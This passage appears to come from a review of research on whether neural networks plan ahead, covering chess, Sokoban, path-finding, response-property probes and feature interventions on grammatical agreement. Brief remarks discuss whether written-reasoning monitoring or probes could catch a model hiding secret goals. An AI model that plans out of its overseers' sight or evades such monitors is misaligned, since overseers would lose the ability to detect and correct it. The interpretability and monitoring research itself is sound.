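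A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is convincing evidence that the network represents a move it may make two half-moves later and uses it to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, so they claim only look-ahead, not search.

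The selection of puzzles also favours look-ahead. In 83% of the selected puzzles (47% before selection), the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this overlap. The results are weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in quiet positions.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to forget, and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in determining the move.

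### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull the boxes, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play by reinforcement learning, with no built-in simulator for predicting the results of its actions. The network is recurrent, meaning it can process the same board repeatedly, and it does so three times before each move.

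Bush and colleagues require evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's hidden states than from the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

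The decoded routes also changed as the network processed the board. In some examples, the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one, and in others it switched a box to a different target. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel, bidirectional search. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 additional rounds of processing this allowed.

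To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They steered the agent by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and its vector for a direction at the start of the long route.

The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the longer route, in percent. The random vectors had a similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
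|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Bush and colleagues stopped adding the direction vector once the agent or box had passed the first square, and the agent completed the rest of the long route without it, though they kept blocking the short route at every step. Plans decoded after the intervention show new routes on the board, so the vectors probably did more than control individual moves.

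There is therefore strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. The evidence for evaluation consists mainly of selected examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one. Evaluation would produce such a change, but a network could also improve a route gradually without ever assessing the whole of it. Still, this study comes closest to showing all the abilities described at the start, including revision, which neither the chess study nor the tree study tested.

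### Language models with blocks and graphs

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, looked for similar plans in two language models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. The task was Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of coloured blocks one block at a time. In one problem, the white block is on the gray one, and the goal is to put gray on black. The model has to pick up white, put it on the table, pick up gray and put it on black, filling in one missing word at each step. After fine-tuning, the models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans, which had six steps.

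Men and colleagues then trained probes on 400 problems that the models had solved. At the first step, a probe on Llama-2 predicted the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, and accuracy improved as that step approached. Guessing among six colours would give about 0.17. But the prompt shows the finished stacks, so a probe may infer much of the last step from the goal even if the model has no plan. Bush and colleagues controlled for this by training probes on the board itself. The Blocksworld result needs a similar comparison, and it comes from only about 80 test problems.

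Their intervention doesn't establish that the model looks ahead. They hid the colours in all the steps written so far, then revealed those in one step. Revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by up to 0.24, which they take as causal evidence of look-ahead. However, the earlier steps record where the blocks have gone, and a model that never looked beyond its next move would need that information too. To test for a plan, they would have had to alter the model's internal representation of a future step and check whether the current step changed.

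The path-star task gives a clearer result for language models because choosing the correct first node requires look-ahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which learned to trace arms of four or five nodes. They also tested GPT-5.4 (March 2026) with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off, and it traced arms of seven nodes. The measure is generous because a model passes if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

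Models trained on five-step graphs could solve graphs of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. When the fine-tuned models failed on deeper graphs, they mostly named a node on the correct arm, as if they had stopped tracing too early, like answering 2 instead of 8 in Frydenlund's example. A model allowed to write out the backward trace learned to solve 20-step graphs within 20 training updates.

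Xu and colleagues see this as some support for monitoring a model's written reasoning, because a model that can't discover a long plan internally may have to write it down. That conclusion seems reasonable for tasks like theirs, where each model trains at one depth and only a complete solution earns a reward. It is less reassuring for language models in general, because their training data contain easy and hard versions of many problems, and such mixtures allowed small transformers to learn much longer traces.

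### Why these results may not carry over to text

Planning was unusually useful for the tasks these specialised networks learned. The chess network was trained on games in which an earlier model had used explicit search, and in Sokoban a short-sighted move can make the puzzle unsolvable. By contrast, experiments on myopic training suggest that a model can predict most tokens in ordinary text well without preparing for later ones. Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their findings.

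The chess and Sokoban networks also differ from ordinary language models in architecture. The chess network can pass information between any two squares, so information about a later move can go directly to the square of the current one. The Sokoban network can work on a plan over many rounds. An ordinary language model can't use tokens it hasn't written yet, and it computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a transformer of this type, but they gave it separate tokens for the two ends of a link, and they don't know whether models trained on natural language use the same method.

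Researchers also have a better idea of where to look for a plan in games. Jenner and colleagues could patch h4 because they knew the winning line, and Bush and colleagues could decode a route square by square. A sentence, by contrast, may have many good continuations, and no particular position is reserved for its last word. Nainani and colleagues criticise earlier planning studies, including those on chess and Sokoban, for relying on fixed distances, task-specific probes or narrow domains.

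## Predicting future text from a model's hidden states

Ordinary text has no obvious place to look for a plan, so many studies train a decoder on a model's hidden states and measure how much of the upcoming text it can predict. This method can be used with almost any model and any text, but a decoder can succeed even when the model has no plan. For example, it can learn to predict the output of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6.

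### From the next few tokens to the next paragraph

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" into a second run on unrelated text and checked whether the model still produced "York" after "New". The method worked best when they replaced the unrelated text with ten vectors trained to draw out the information. With hidden states from the middle layers, this version predicted the token after next with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it.

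The second run received the correct tokens in between as well as the copied hidden state, so its predictions did not come from the hidden state alone. To produce "York", for example, the model also had the word "New". Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The method was right about the following token 26% of the time when the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%. The breadcrumbs account predicts this difference.

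Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to decode a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the blank line before it. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B and used two methods. One copies the states at the blank line into a run with no other context and lets the model generate text. The other trains a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate network turns into text.

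They scored each decoded paragraph by its similarity to the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. Text written with no context scored 0.20, the copied states 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, and having it rewrite the paragraph with the full earlier text gave 0.82. The linear map's paragraphs were on a subject in the same or a related field 76% of the time, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15% for the copied states.

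Most of these matches in subject probably don't require a plan for the next paragraph. The prompts asked for a piece with a given title and a short list of topics, so a decoder that recovered only the subject of the whole document would often do well. The main baselines, text written with no context and text written from a few revealed tokens, don't control for this because both lack the prompt. A fairer baseline would be a different paragraph from the same document. The problem is worse in a further experiment, an attempt to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt. Of the decoded outlines, 54% matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even basic details.

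In another experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues separated the next paragraph from the rest of the document by having Gemma-2-9B write consecutive paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. They copied states from single tokens around the break and measured how closely the text generated from them resembled the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model plans fairly little in advance and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the break.

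The rise at the break shows that the state there contains more than the document's general subject. The low figure before the break is weaker evidence that earlier states lack information about the next paragraph. A state copied from the middle of a sentence makes the model finish that sentence, so this method would miss any such information stored for later use. The information could also be spread over several tokens, as Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge.

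### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, make a much larger claim. They argue that a model plans part of its entire response as soon as it has read the prompt. If $H_x$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and $y$ the response, they train a probe $h$ so that

$$h(H_x)\approx g(y)$$

where $g(y)$ is some property of the response that the first token doesn't give away. If the probe does clearly better than a trivial guess, they conclude that the model plans its response.

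They tested six properties. The last column below, which is not from their paper, lists features of the prompt that could let a probe succeed even if the model had no plan.

| Property | Prompts | What the probe predicts | What in the prompt could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | General requests | Number of tokens | How much the request asks for |
| Reasoning steps | Mathematics problems | Number of written steps | How complicated the problem is |
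| Character choice | First sentence of a story | Which of four animals appears next | The story's setting and characters |
| Multiple-choice answer | Common-sense questions | The option chosen after an explanation | The question and its options |
| Answer confidence | Medical and science questions | Whether the answer is correct | How hard the question is |
| Factual consistency | True and false statements | Whether the model judges the statement correctly | How well known the fact is |

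The "answer confidence" probe predicts whether the model's answer will be correct, not the model's internal or stated confidence, so its name is misleading.

The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and the base version of each. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. The probes beat random guessing on the other four properties in both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues balanced the classes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time for four animals, 20% for five answer options and 50% for a correct or incorrect answer.

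The probes also did better than chance on new datasets. For example, a probe trained on grade-school arithmetic problems could predict the number of steps for problems in a different mathematics dataset. Very small probes were enough, with performance levelling off at around 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property. The probes are therefore unlikely to have simply memorised their training examples.

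However, some of the hidden states came from partway through a response, because Dong and colleagues enlarged their datasets by cutting responses off several tokens before the revealing word and recording the state there. These examples were in both the training and test data, so the scores probably depend partly on clues in words the model had already written. Such clues can't fully explain the results for the animals, because Hanna and Ameisen's probe used only the last token of the prompt and still did well on Llama-3 8B.

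Dong and colleagues also probed models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for response properties such as length and choice of animal. Within each of four families, probes did better on larger models, though size didn't predict the scores across families. They describe this as planning ability growing with scale. But larger models also have longer hidden vectors, which give a probe more dimensions to use, and their responses may be more predictable from the prompt. The trend didn't hold in Qwen-3, where Hanna and Ameisen's animal probes scored nearly 0.6 on the 8-billion and 32-billion models but below 0.5 on the 14-billion model.

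### Can a model predict its own response?

In another test, Dong and colleagues asked each tuned model to estimate how many tokens its answer would have before giving it. They gave the base models examples with the correct lengths. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the lengths of the responses they had given earlier, and most of the tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did far better, which Dong and colleagues interpret as a gap between what the models plan and what they can report.

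The comparison isn't quite fair. The probe trained on many prompts labelled with the true length, while the tuned models had no such examples. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt and could change the answer. A better test would train a separate system to predict the length from the prompt's text alone. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy could be explained without a hidden plan in the model for how much to write.

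### A plan or a property of the prompt?

Dong and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at every step, so the prompt determined the response and all its properties. A hidden state that represents the prompt well can therefore contain everything a probe needs to predict the response, even if the model works out the response one token at a time.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt can't show that a model has a plan by the end of the prompt. If a model writes ten stories from one prompt, some with a fox and others with an owl, its hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical every time. Those states might make a fox more likely, but they can't contain the choice of a fox in one story and an owl in another. Sampling could reveal a choice made later, after the stories have started to differ. To show that the hidden states at the end of the prompt contain a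 plan, researchers have to change those states and check whether the response changes as expected.

Hanna and Ameisen's patching test, described earlier, replaced hidden states with those from another prompt, but the model seldom produced that prompt's animal. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases, even though the replaced states guaranteed that the continuation would start with the other prompt's first word. The information the probe found at this position usually did not determine the animal.

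Replacing more positions wouldn't improve the test. Replacing the states of the whole prompt would in effect give the model a different story, so a different animal would prove nothing. A stronger test would isolate a representation of, say, "fox", change only that, and check whether the story changes to suit the new animal.

The probes therefore seem mostly to find properties of the prompt that make some responses more likely. The clearest examples are probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. If a probe predicts that a model will get a medical question wrong, it has presumably detected that the question is hard or the topic obscure, since the model is unlikely to be planning a mistake. Similarly, a request for a detailed explanation usually gets a long answer, and a story set in a park makes some animals more likely than others.

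Dong and colleagues argue against a simple statistical explanation on the grounds that the information builds up through the layers instead of being present in the input vectors. This buildup shows that the model computes something relevant to the response, but it could still be a property of the question, such as its difficulty, which also takes several layers to work out.

The multiple-choice answers are the best candidate for a plan. The model has to explain its reasoning before naming an option, but it may well be able to answer a common-sense question immediately. When asked where Sammy should go to be near people, the model could already represent the option "populated areas" before it writes any explanation. The probe results fit this account, but they don't show that the early answer shapes the explanation or the final choice. Dong and colleagues leave the causal role of these representations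 to future work.

They also found that predictions for two of the properties were accurate early in the response, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. They interpreted this as the model planning at first, then writing more locally, then planning again. The dip might instead occur because the hidden state in the middle of a sentence mostly contains information for finishing that sentence. The model could still retrieve a plan from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, because its attention heads can read those states at any time.

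Such probes can be useful whether or not they find plans. Dong and colleagues suggest using them to catch likely mistakes early or to estimate how much computing time a request will need, and both uses need only accurate predictions. Monitoring a model for secret goals is harder, because a probe that has learned which responses usually follow which prompts may fail exactly when the model departs from its usual behaviour.

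### What controls can rule out

Researchers have long worried that a powerful probe might learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. In a control task for parts of speech, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Run" might always be category 7. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang measure

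$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may owe its success to its own capacity to learn.

This control would add little to the response-planning experiments. A probe can memorise random labels for words because words recur between training and test data. Most of the prompts occur only once, so a probe trained on random labels for whole prompts would fail on new ones, however powerful it was. High selectivity also wouldn't show whether a probe had detected a plan or a property of the prompt. To test that, researchers could train probes of the same size on a different model's hidden states as it reads the same prompts. If these probes predicted the first model's responses as well as the original probes did, the information would probably not be a plan specific to the first model.

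Control tasks also can't show whether the model uses the information a probe recovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes can recover properties that a model's task doesn't require. Similarly, a language model's hidden states can encode that a story mentions a garden even if the model never uses this when choosing an animal.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues raise a further problem with comparing probes. If the target is always 0, a probe will predict it perfectly even though the hidden state shares no information with it. If the target instead copies a number in the hidden state half the time and is 0 otherwise, the state shares a lot of information with it, but the probe will often be wrong. So a probe may predict the fifth token ahead as well as the second only because the fifth is less varied.

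Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran their own test with probes on a model trained on an artificial grammar. The probes' accuracy was clearly above chance only for the immediate next token and barely changed with distance after that. Probes that predicted future hidden states had about the same error at every distance. The researchers therefore use a different measure, which doesn't require training a network to predict future tokens or hidden states.

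### Measuring shared information

Their method first compresses a large set of hidden states into a single code. An encoder turns the states into a vector $r$, and the method then selects the closest of $K$ stored vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

$$Z=\arg\min_k \lVert r-e_k\rVert^2$$

The number $Z$ is the code. A decoder learns to reconstruct the original states from the selected vector, which forces the codes to preserve the main differences between sets of states. Neither the encoder nor the decoder learns to predict later text.

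In the grammar experiment, the first set contains the hidden states for the whole opening of a sequence, at every layer except the last. The method reduces these states, about 135,000 numbers on average, to one of 256 codes. The second set is a single decision state, the final-layer vector from which the model computes a later token. A separately trained encoder reduces its 768 numbers to one of 64 codes.

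The researchers then run the model on many sequences and count how often each pair of codes occurs together. From these counts they estimate the mutual information,

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If each side has two equally common codes and they always occur in the same pairs, the mutual information is one bit. If the codes are independent, it is zero. Finally, the researchers divide every value by the largest value in the same experiment.

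They warn that only comparisons within one setting are meaningful. The number of codes limits the mutual information (64 codes can hold at most six bits), and compression discards an unknown share of what the hidden states contain. The losses are large, since the decoder's error in reconstructing the opening states was 47% of their size for the grammar and 75% for one of the path-finding tasks. In tests with artificial pairs whose true mutual information they knew, the estimates were in the right order, which supports using the method for comparisons.

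### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on each task. On the grammar task, the opening of a sequence shared the most information with the state that determines the next token. Ten tokens later, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of that level. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline.

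In the path-finding tasks, a model receives links in random order and has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In a simplified example, the links are 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2, and both 1, 9, 5, 2 and 1, 3, 7, 2 are correct. On paths of four nodes, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the choice of the first, so the information didn't steadily decline along the path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the goal.

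That may be right, but the prompt could also explain the result. In the short task, four long paths leave the start and only two of them reach the goal. A hidden state that recorded only the two nodes next to the goal would narrow down the second intermediate node, even if the model hadn't chosen a route. The grammar results may likewise reflect the task more than the model. If a grammar allows several continuations at most points, later tokens will be harder and harder to predict from the opening, whether or not the model plans.

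So mutual information avoids the problem of an overpowered probe but not the one that affected the response-planning study. Earlier and later states can share information because both depend on the same prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

### Information about the path not taken

Each path-finding problem has two correct paths and at least one decoy, which starts at node 1 but never reaches node 2. The paths share no intermediate nodes. This allows a test of whether a model that writes one correct path also has information about the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the problems that the model solved and calculated

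$$\frac{I(\text{prompt states};\ \text{unused correct path})}{I(\text{prompt states};\ \text{decoy path})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the hidden states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The researchers trained one model to predict only the next token and another to predict several future tokens at once.

| Task | Training | Ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
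| Paths of four nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Paths of four nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Paths of six nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Paths of six nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models distinguish the unused correct path from a decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness. A model could show it without comparing the two correct paths and picking one. If it traced links backward from the goal, it would find both correct paths and miss the decoy, and its hidden states would produce a ratio above 1.

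They also say the lower ratios for six-node paths show that information about alternatives weakens as paths get longer. This goes against their own warning. For short paths, they compressed the whole path into one code, but for long paths they calculated each node's information separately and took the average. This change in method could partly explain the fall from 7.60 to 1.45.

### Training on several future tokens

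Multi-token training adds an explicit reward for looking ahead. During training, extra output layers predict tokens further on from the same hidden state, and the loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t\sum_{\gamma=1}^{\Gamma}\log p(x_{t+\gamma}\mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the number of tokens to predict, which was four for the grammar and two for the paths. With $\Gamma=1$, this is ordinary next-token training. Both models generate one token at a time when in use.

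If next-token training made models short-sighted, the extra reward should have extended their horizon. With the reward, information about later tokens declined only slightly more slowly in the grammar. On six-node paths, that information was spread somewhat more evenly, and the model solved 85% of problems instead of 60%. On four-node paths, the model trained with the reward solved slightly fewer problems and had the lower ratio. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training do not differ consistently.

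This supports the earlier finding that next-token training can produce preparation when a task requires it. It doesn't show that multi-token training is useless, because a gain of 25 percentage points on the longer paths is large, and such coarse codes may miss the change that caused it.

### Natural text

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on web pages and measured which earlier hidden states shared the most information with the state that decides the next token. They divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 positions. The most recent block and the last layers shared the most, though earlier blocks and lower layers still shared some. The pattern was similar for the token after next. They didn't repeat the test of alternative paths on natural text, where nobody could list all the good continuations.

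They go further and claim that, within the most recent block, most of this information comes from the very last position. Their calculation doesn't support that. Let $F$ be the code for the last position, $E$ the codes for the 15 positions before it and $D$ the code for the decision. The information that the earlier positions add to the last one is

$$I(E;D\mid F)=I(E,F;D)-I(F;D)$$

The appendix subtracts $I(E;D)$ instead of $I(F;D)$. The result, about 0.3 on the paper's scale, is an estimate of what the last position adds to the other 15. The whole block scores much higher than 0.3, so most of the information would be available without the last position. This is nearly the opposite of the paper's claim. The difference between recent and older blocks doesn't depend on this calculation.

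Even that difference is little evidence about planning, because it shows where information about the present decision is, not when the model formed it. The model could have made a plan much earlier and copied it forward into the most recent states.

### Concepts a model is ready to express

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses the effects of hidden states instead of a trained probe. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

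The lens is therefore designed to find content that a model holds before writing it. Anthropic, which develops Claude and carried out the research, says these representations partly cause Claude's performance on some tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it comes from changing the model's internal states.

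However, a concept can be ready to be expressed without the model planning to write it later. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. "France" could be a step towards the answer "Paris" and never appear in the text. To meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, the representation would have to cause the model to write "France" later and shape the words leading up to it.

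The lens could also miss some plans. Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and correct grammar. Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow is a matter of grammar, so a model might make that kind of plan outside the J-space.

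## Intervention experiments on grammar, question answering and code

Grammar makes some plans easy to test, because changing a model's representation of a planned noun such as "accountant" should also change the article before it. Researchers have run similar experiments on articles, verbs, short answers and small programs, but most of the plans found so far extend only a few tokens ahead.

### Transcoders and feature circuits

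The auxiliary networks that Hanna and Ameisen use are transcoders, which learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input by way of sparse features. For a block with input $h$, a transcoder computes

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \tilde h'=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ lists how active each feature is, $f$ sets negative values to zero, and $\tilde h'$ is the transcoder's estimate of the block's output $h'$. The transcoder is trained to estimate $h'$ accurately with few active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that one feature adds to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate which words that feature makes more likely.

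To intervene on a feature, they change its entry in $z$ to get a new list $z^*$, then add $W_{\text{dec}}(z^*-z)$ to the real block's output. This leaves the rest of the output unchanged, including whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

A feature circuit shows which features led to a particular output. Hanna and Ameisen build one for each prompt, using an algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025. They replace every feed-forward block with its transcoder, plus a correction for the transcoder's error on that prompt, so the output doesn't change. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors between layers at the values they had on that prompt. The input $u_j$ to any feature is then a plain weighted sum of earlier features' activations, and the direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ is

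$$A_{i\to j}=z_i\,\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial z_i}$$

with all other features held constant. These effects are the arrows of the graph. In the graph for the accountant sentence in Qwen-3 14B, features for accountants activate features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an".

The arrows in a circuit are exact only while attention stays fixed, so the circuit misses any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. Researchers also label the features by hand. For both reasons, Hanna and Ameisen checked their circuits by changing features in the original model.

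### Three agreement tasks

Each task in the study leads the model towards a predictable content word, preceded by a small grammatical word that has to agree with it. The study measured recall, the share of items requiring a given form on which the model produces that form. Overall accuracy would be misleading, since a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the article items.

| Choice | Prompt | Correct continuation | Items | Recall of the rarer form |
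|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 | 0 at 0.6B and 1.7B, over 80% at 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 | Very low at 0.6B and 1.7B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | 411 | Rises with size, never above 60% |

All the models did well on the commoner English forms, "a" and "are".

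The small models fail on "is" despite getting the arithmetic right. Every model gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, and the small models did so even with the wrong verb, producing sentences such as "now there are 1 dog remaining". These models could work out the number after the verb but didn't use it to choose the verb.

Training data seem to matter as well as model size. The base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an", but only the tuned versions reached high recall on "is". Hanna and Ameisen point out that the article task resembles ordinary web text, whereas arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning. This fits their view that models learn to plan for one common situation at a time instead of acquiring a general ability.

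### Removing and strengthening the planned word

To test many prompts automatically, Hanna and Ameisen classified a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last token of the prompt and was linked to the expected word. A feature counted as linked if it made the word more likely or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

On prompts where the model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero. On prompts where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five. Zeroing made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying made it much more likely where the model had wrongly preferred "a". The verb task gave similar results for "is". As a control, they changed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

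Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model uses information about the noun only to switch to "an". But it also limits the finding to "an", which is the correct article in only 105 of the 458 items.

The interventions also worked on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, whose recall of "an" was only moderate. When these models failed, they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded, and the two smallest models seldom had any. Because multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it at zero, the intervention can only have helped where a model already represented the noun, but too weakly to affect the article.

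In Spanish, neither intervention had much effect. The models had few active planning features, and these tended to respond to the English word for the object, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two conditions, and these interventions mostly address one of them, since they measure the article and not the noun. In another experiment, which covers the noun, they boosted the same kind of features while the models continued children's stories. The planned word often appeared, but "a" or "an" seldom came before it. A feature for "accountant" can therefore cause a model to write "accountant", and in a suitable sentence it can also cause "an", but the two effects don't always occur together.

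### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

The results might have a simpler explanation. The vector for "accountant" could point partly towards "an" because the two words often occur together. If some other mechanism made both "a" and "an" more likely whenever an article was due, this small effect would be enough to select "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only their direct effect on the output remained. Setting the planning features to zero then did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt about as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore passes through other features, probably including those that promote "an".

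That test doesn't rule out that a model treats "an accountant" as a single expression that spans several tokens. Producing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a long name, and it would be odd to call that planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also use a representation of "1" to choose "is" in "there is 1 dog left", and nobody would think of "is 1" as a stored expression. This answers the phrase objection well, but to choose "is", a model only needs to have worked out that one dog remains. It could use that fact for the verb and again for the number, without having selected "1" as a later output. Their definition allows a plan for a concept as well as for a token, so they can still count this as planning if the representation causes both words, though in a weaker sense than choosing a particular noun.

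A small test in Chinese gives mixed support. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which one is right. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that break off before the measure word. They suppressed the features for the expected noun and boosted those for a noun from another sentence. The measure word switched to suit the new noun between 20% and 52.2% of the time, and success generally rose with model size. However, direct effects alone were about half as strong as the full intervention, a larger share than for English articles. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so simple association may explain much of the effect.

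### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that needs no transcoders, which are expensive to train and don't exist for most models. They build a steering vector from two sets of prompts. Let $P_1$ be questions whose answer is "an elephant" and $P_2$ questions whose answer is "a whale", and let $x(p)$ be the hidden state for prompt $p$ at a chosen layer and token. The vector is the difference between the two average states:

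$$s=m\left(\frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{p\in P_2}x(p)-\frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p\in P_1}x(p)\right)$$

Here $m$ is 1.5. The paper's formula leaves out the two divisions and so shows sums, but the text describes averages, and a footnote calls a multiplier of 1 the natural scale. With 13 training questions per noun, using sums would make the vector 13 times too long.

The test used 20 nouns, half of which take "an", in pairs such as elephant and whale or eye and heart. Maar and colleagues added the vector to one token at or near the end of a question, usually the last word, and let the model answer. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

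In all 23, steering towards a noun made that noun and its matching article more common in the answers. For a question about elephants, steering towards "whale" led to fewer answers with "an" and more with "a". The article comes before the noun, so the vector did more than replace the final word.

When a question strongly suggested one answer, steering toward a different noun produced that noun far less often than a question about it would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun could answer. Maar and colleagues think a model spreads the planned answer over several positions and layers, so changing one of them is not enough. Their results are for the best layer and position in each model, so the effects would be smaller at a typical location.

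The choice of article shows that information at the end of the question affects both words of the answer, but this information may not be a planned answer. The average difference between whale questions and elephant questions includes everything that distinguishes them, such as the sea and trunks. Adding this difference may partly change what the question seems to be about, and the model could then work out a new answer in the usual way. The difference may also contain something about the article itself, because the answer to every whale question takes "a". Freezing other features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help separate these possibilities.

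A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues comes closer to testing for a planned answer. They asked Gemma-3-27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and had it continue from "Now there". Without steering, the model was almost always right. They then steered the model at the question mark, from 3 towards 1 or from 1 towards 3.

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
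|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

In the question about keys, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. To check whether the changed verb had caused the changed number, Maar and colleagues wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". In this case the vector must have carried information about the number, which the model seems to have used for the verb too.

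This control was necessary because the verb does affect which number some models write. When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 14B and 32B an incorrect "is", the models tended to write "1", which agrees with the verb.

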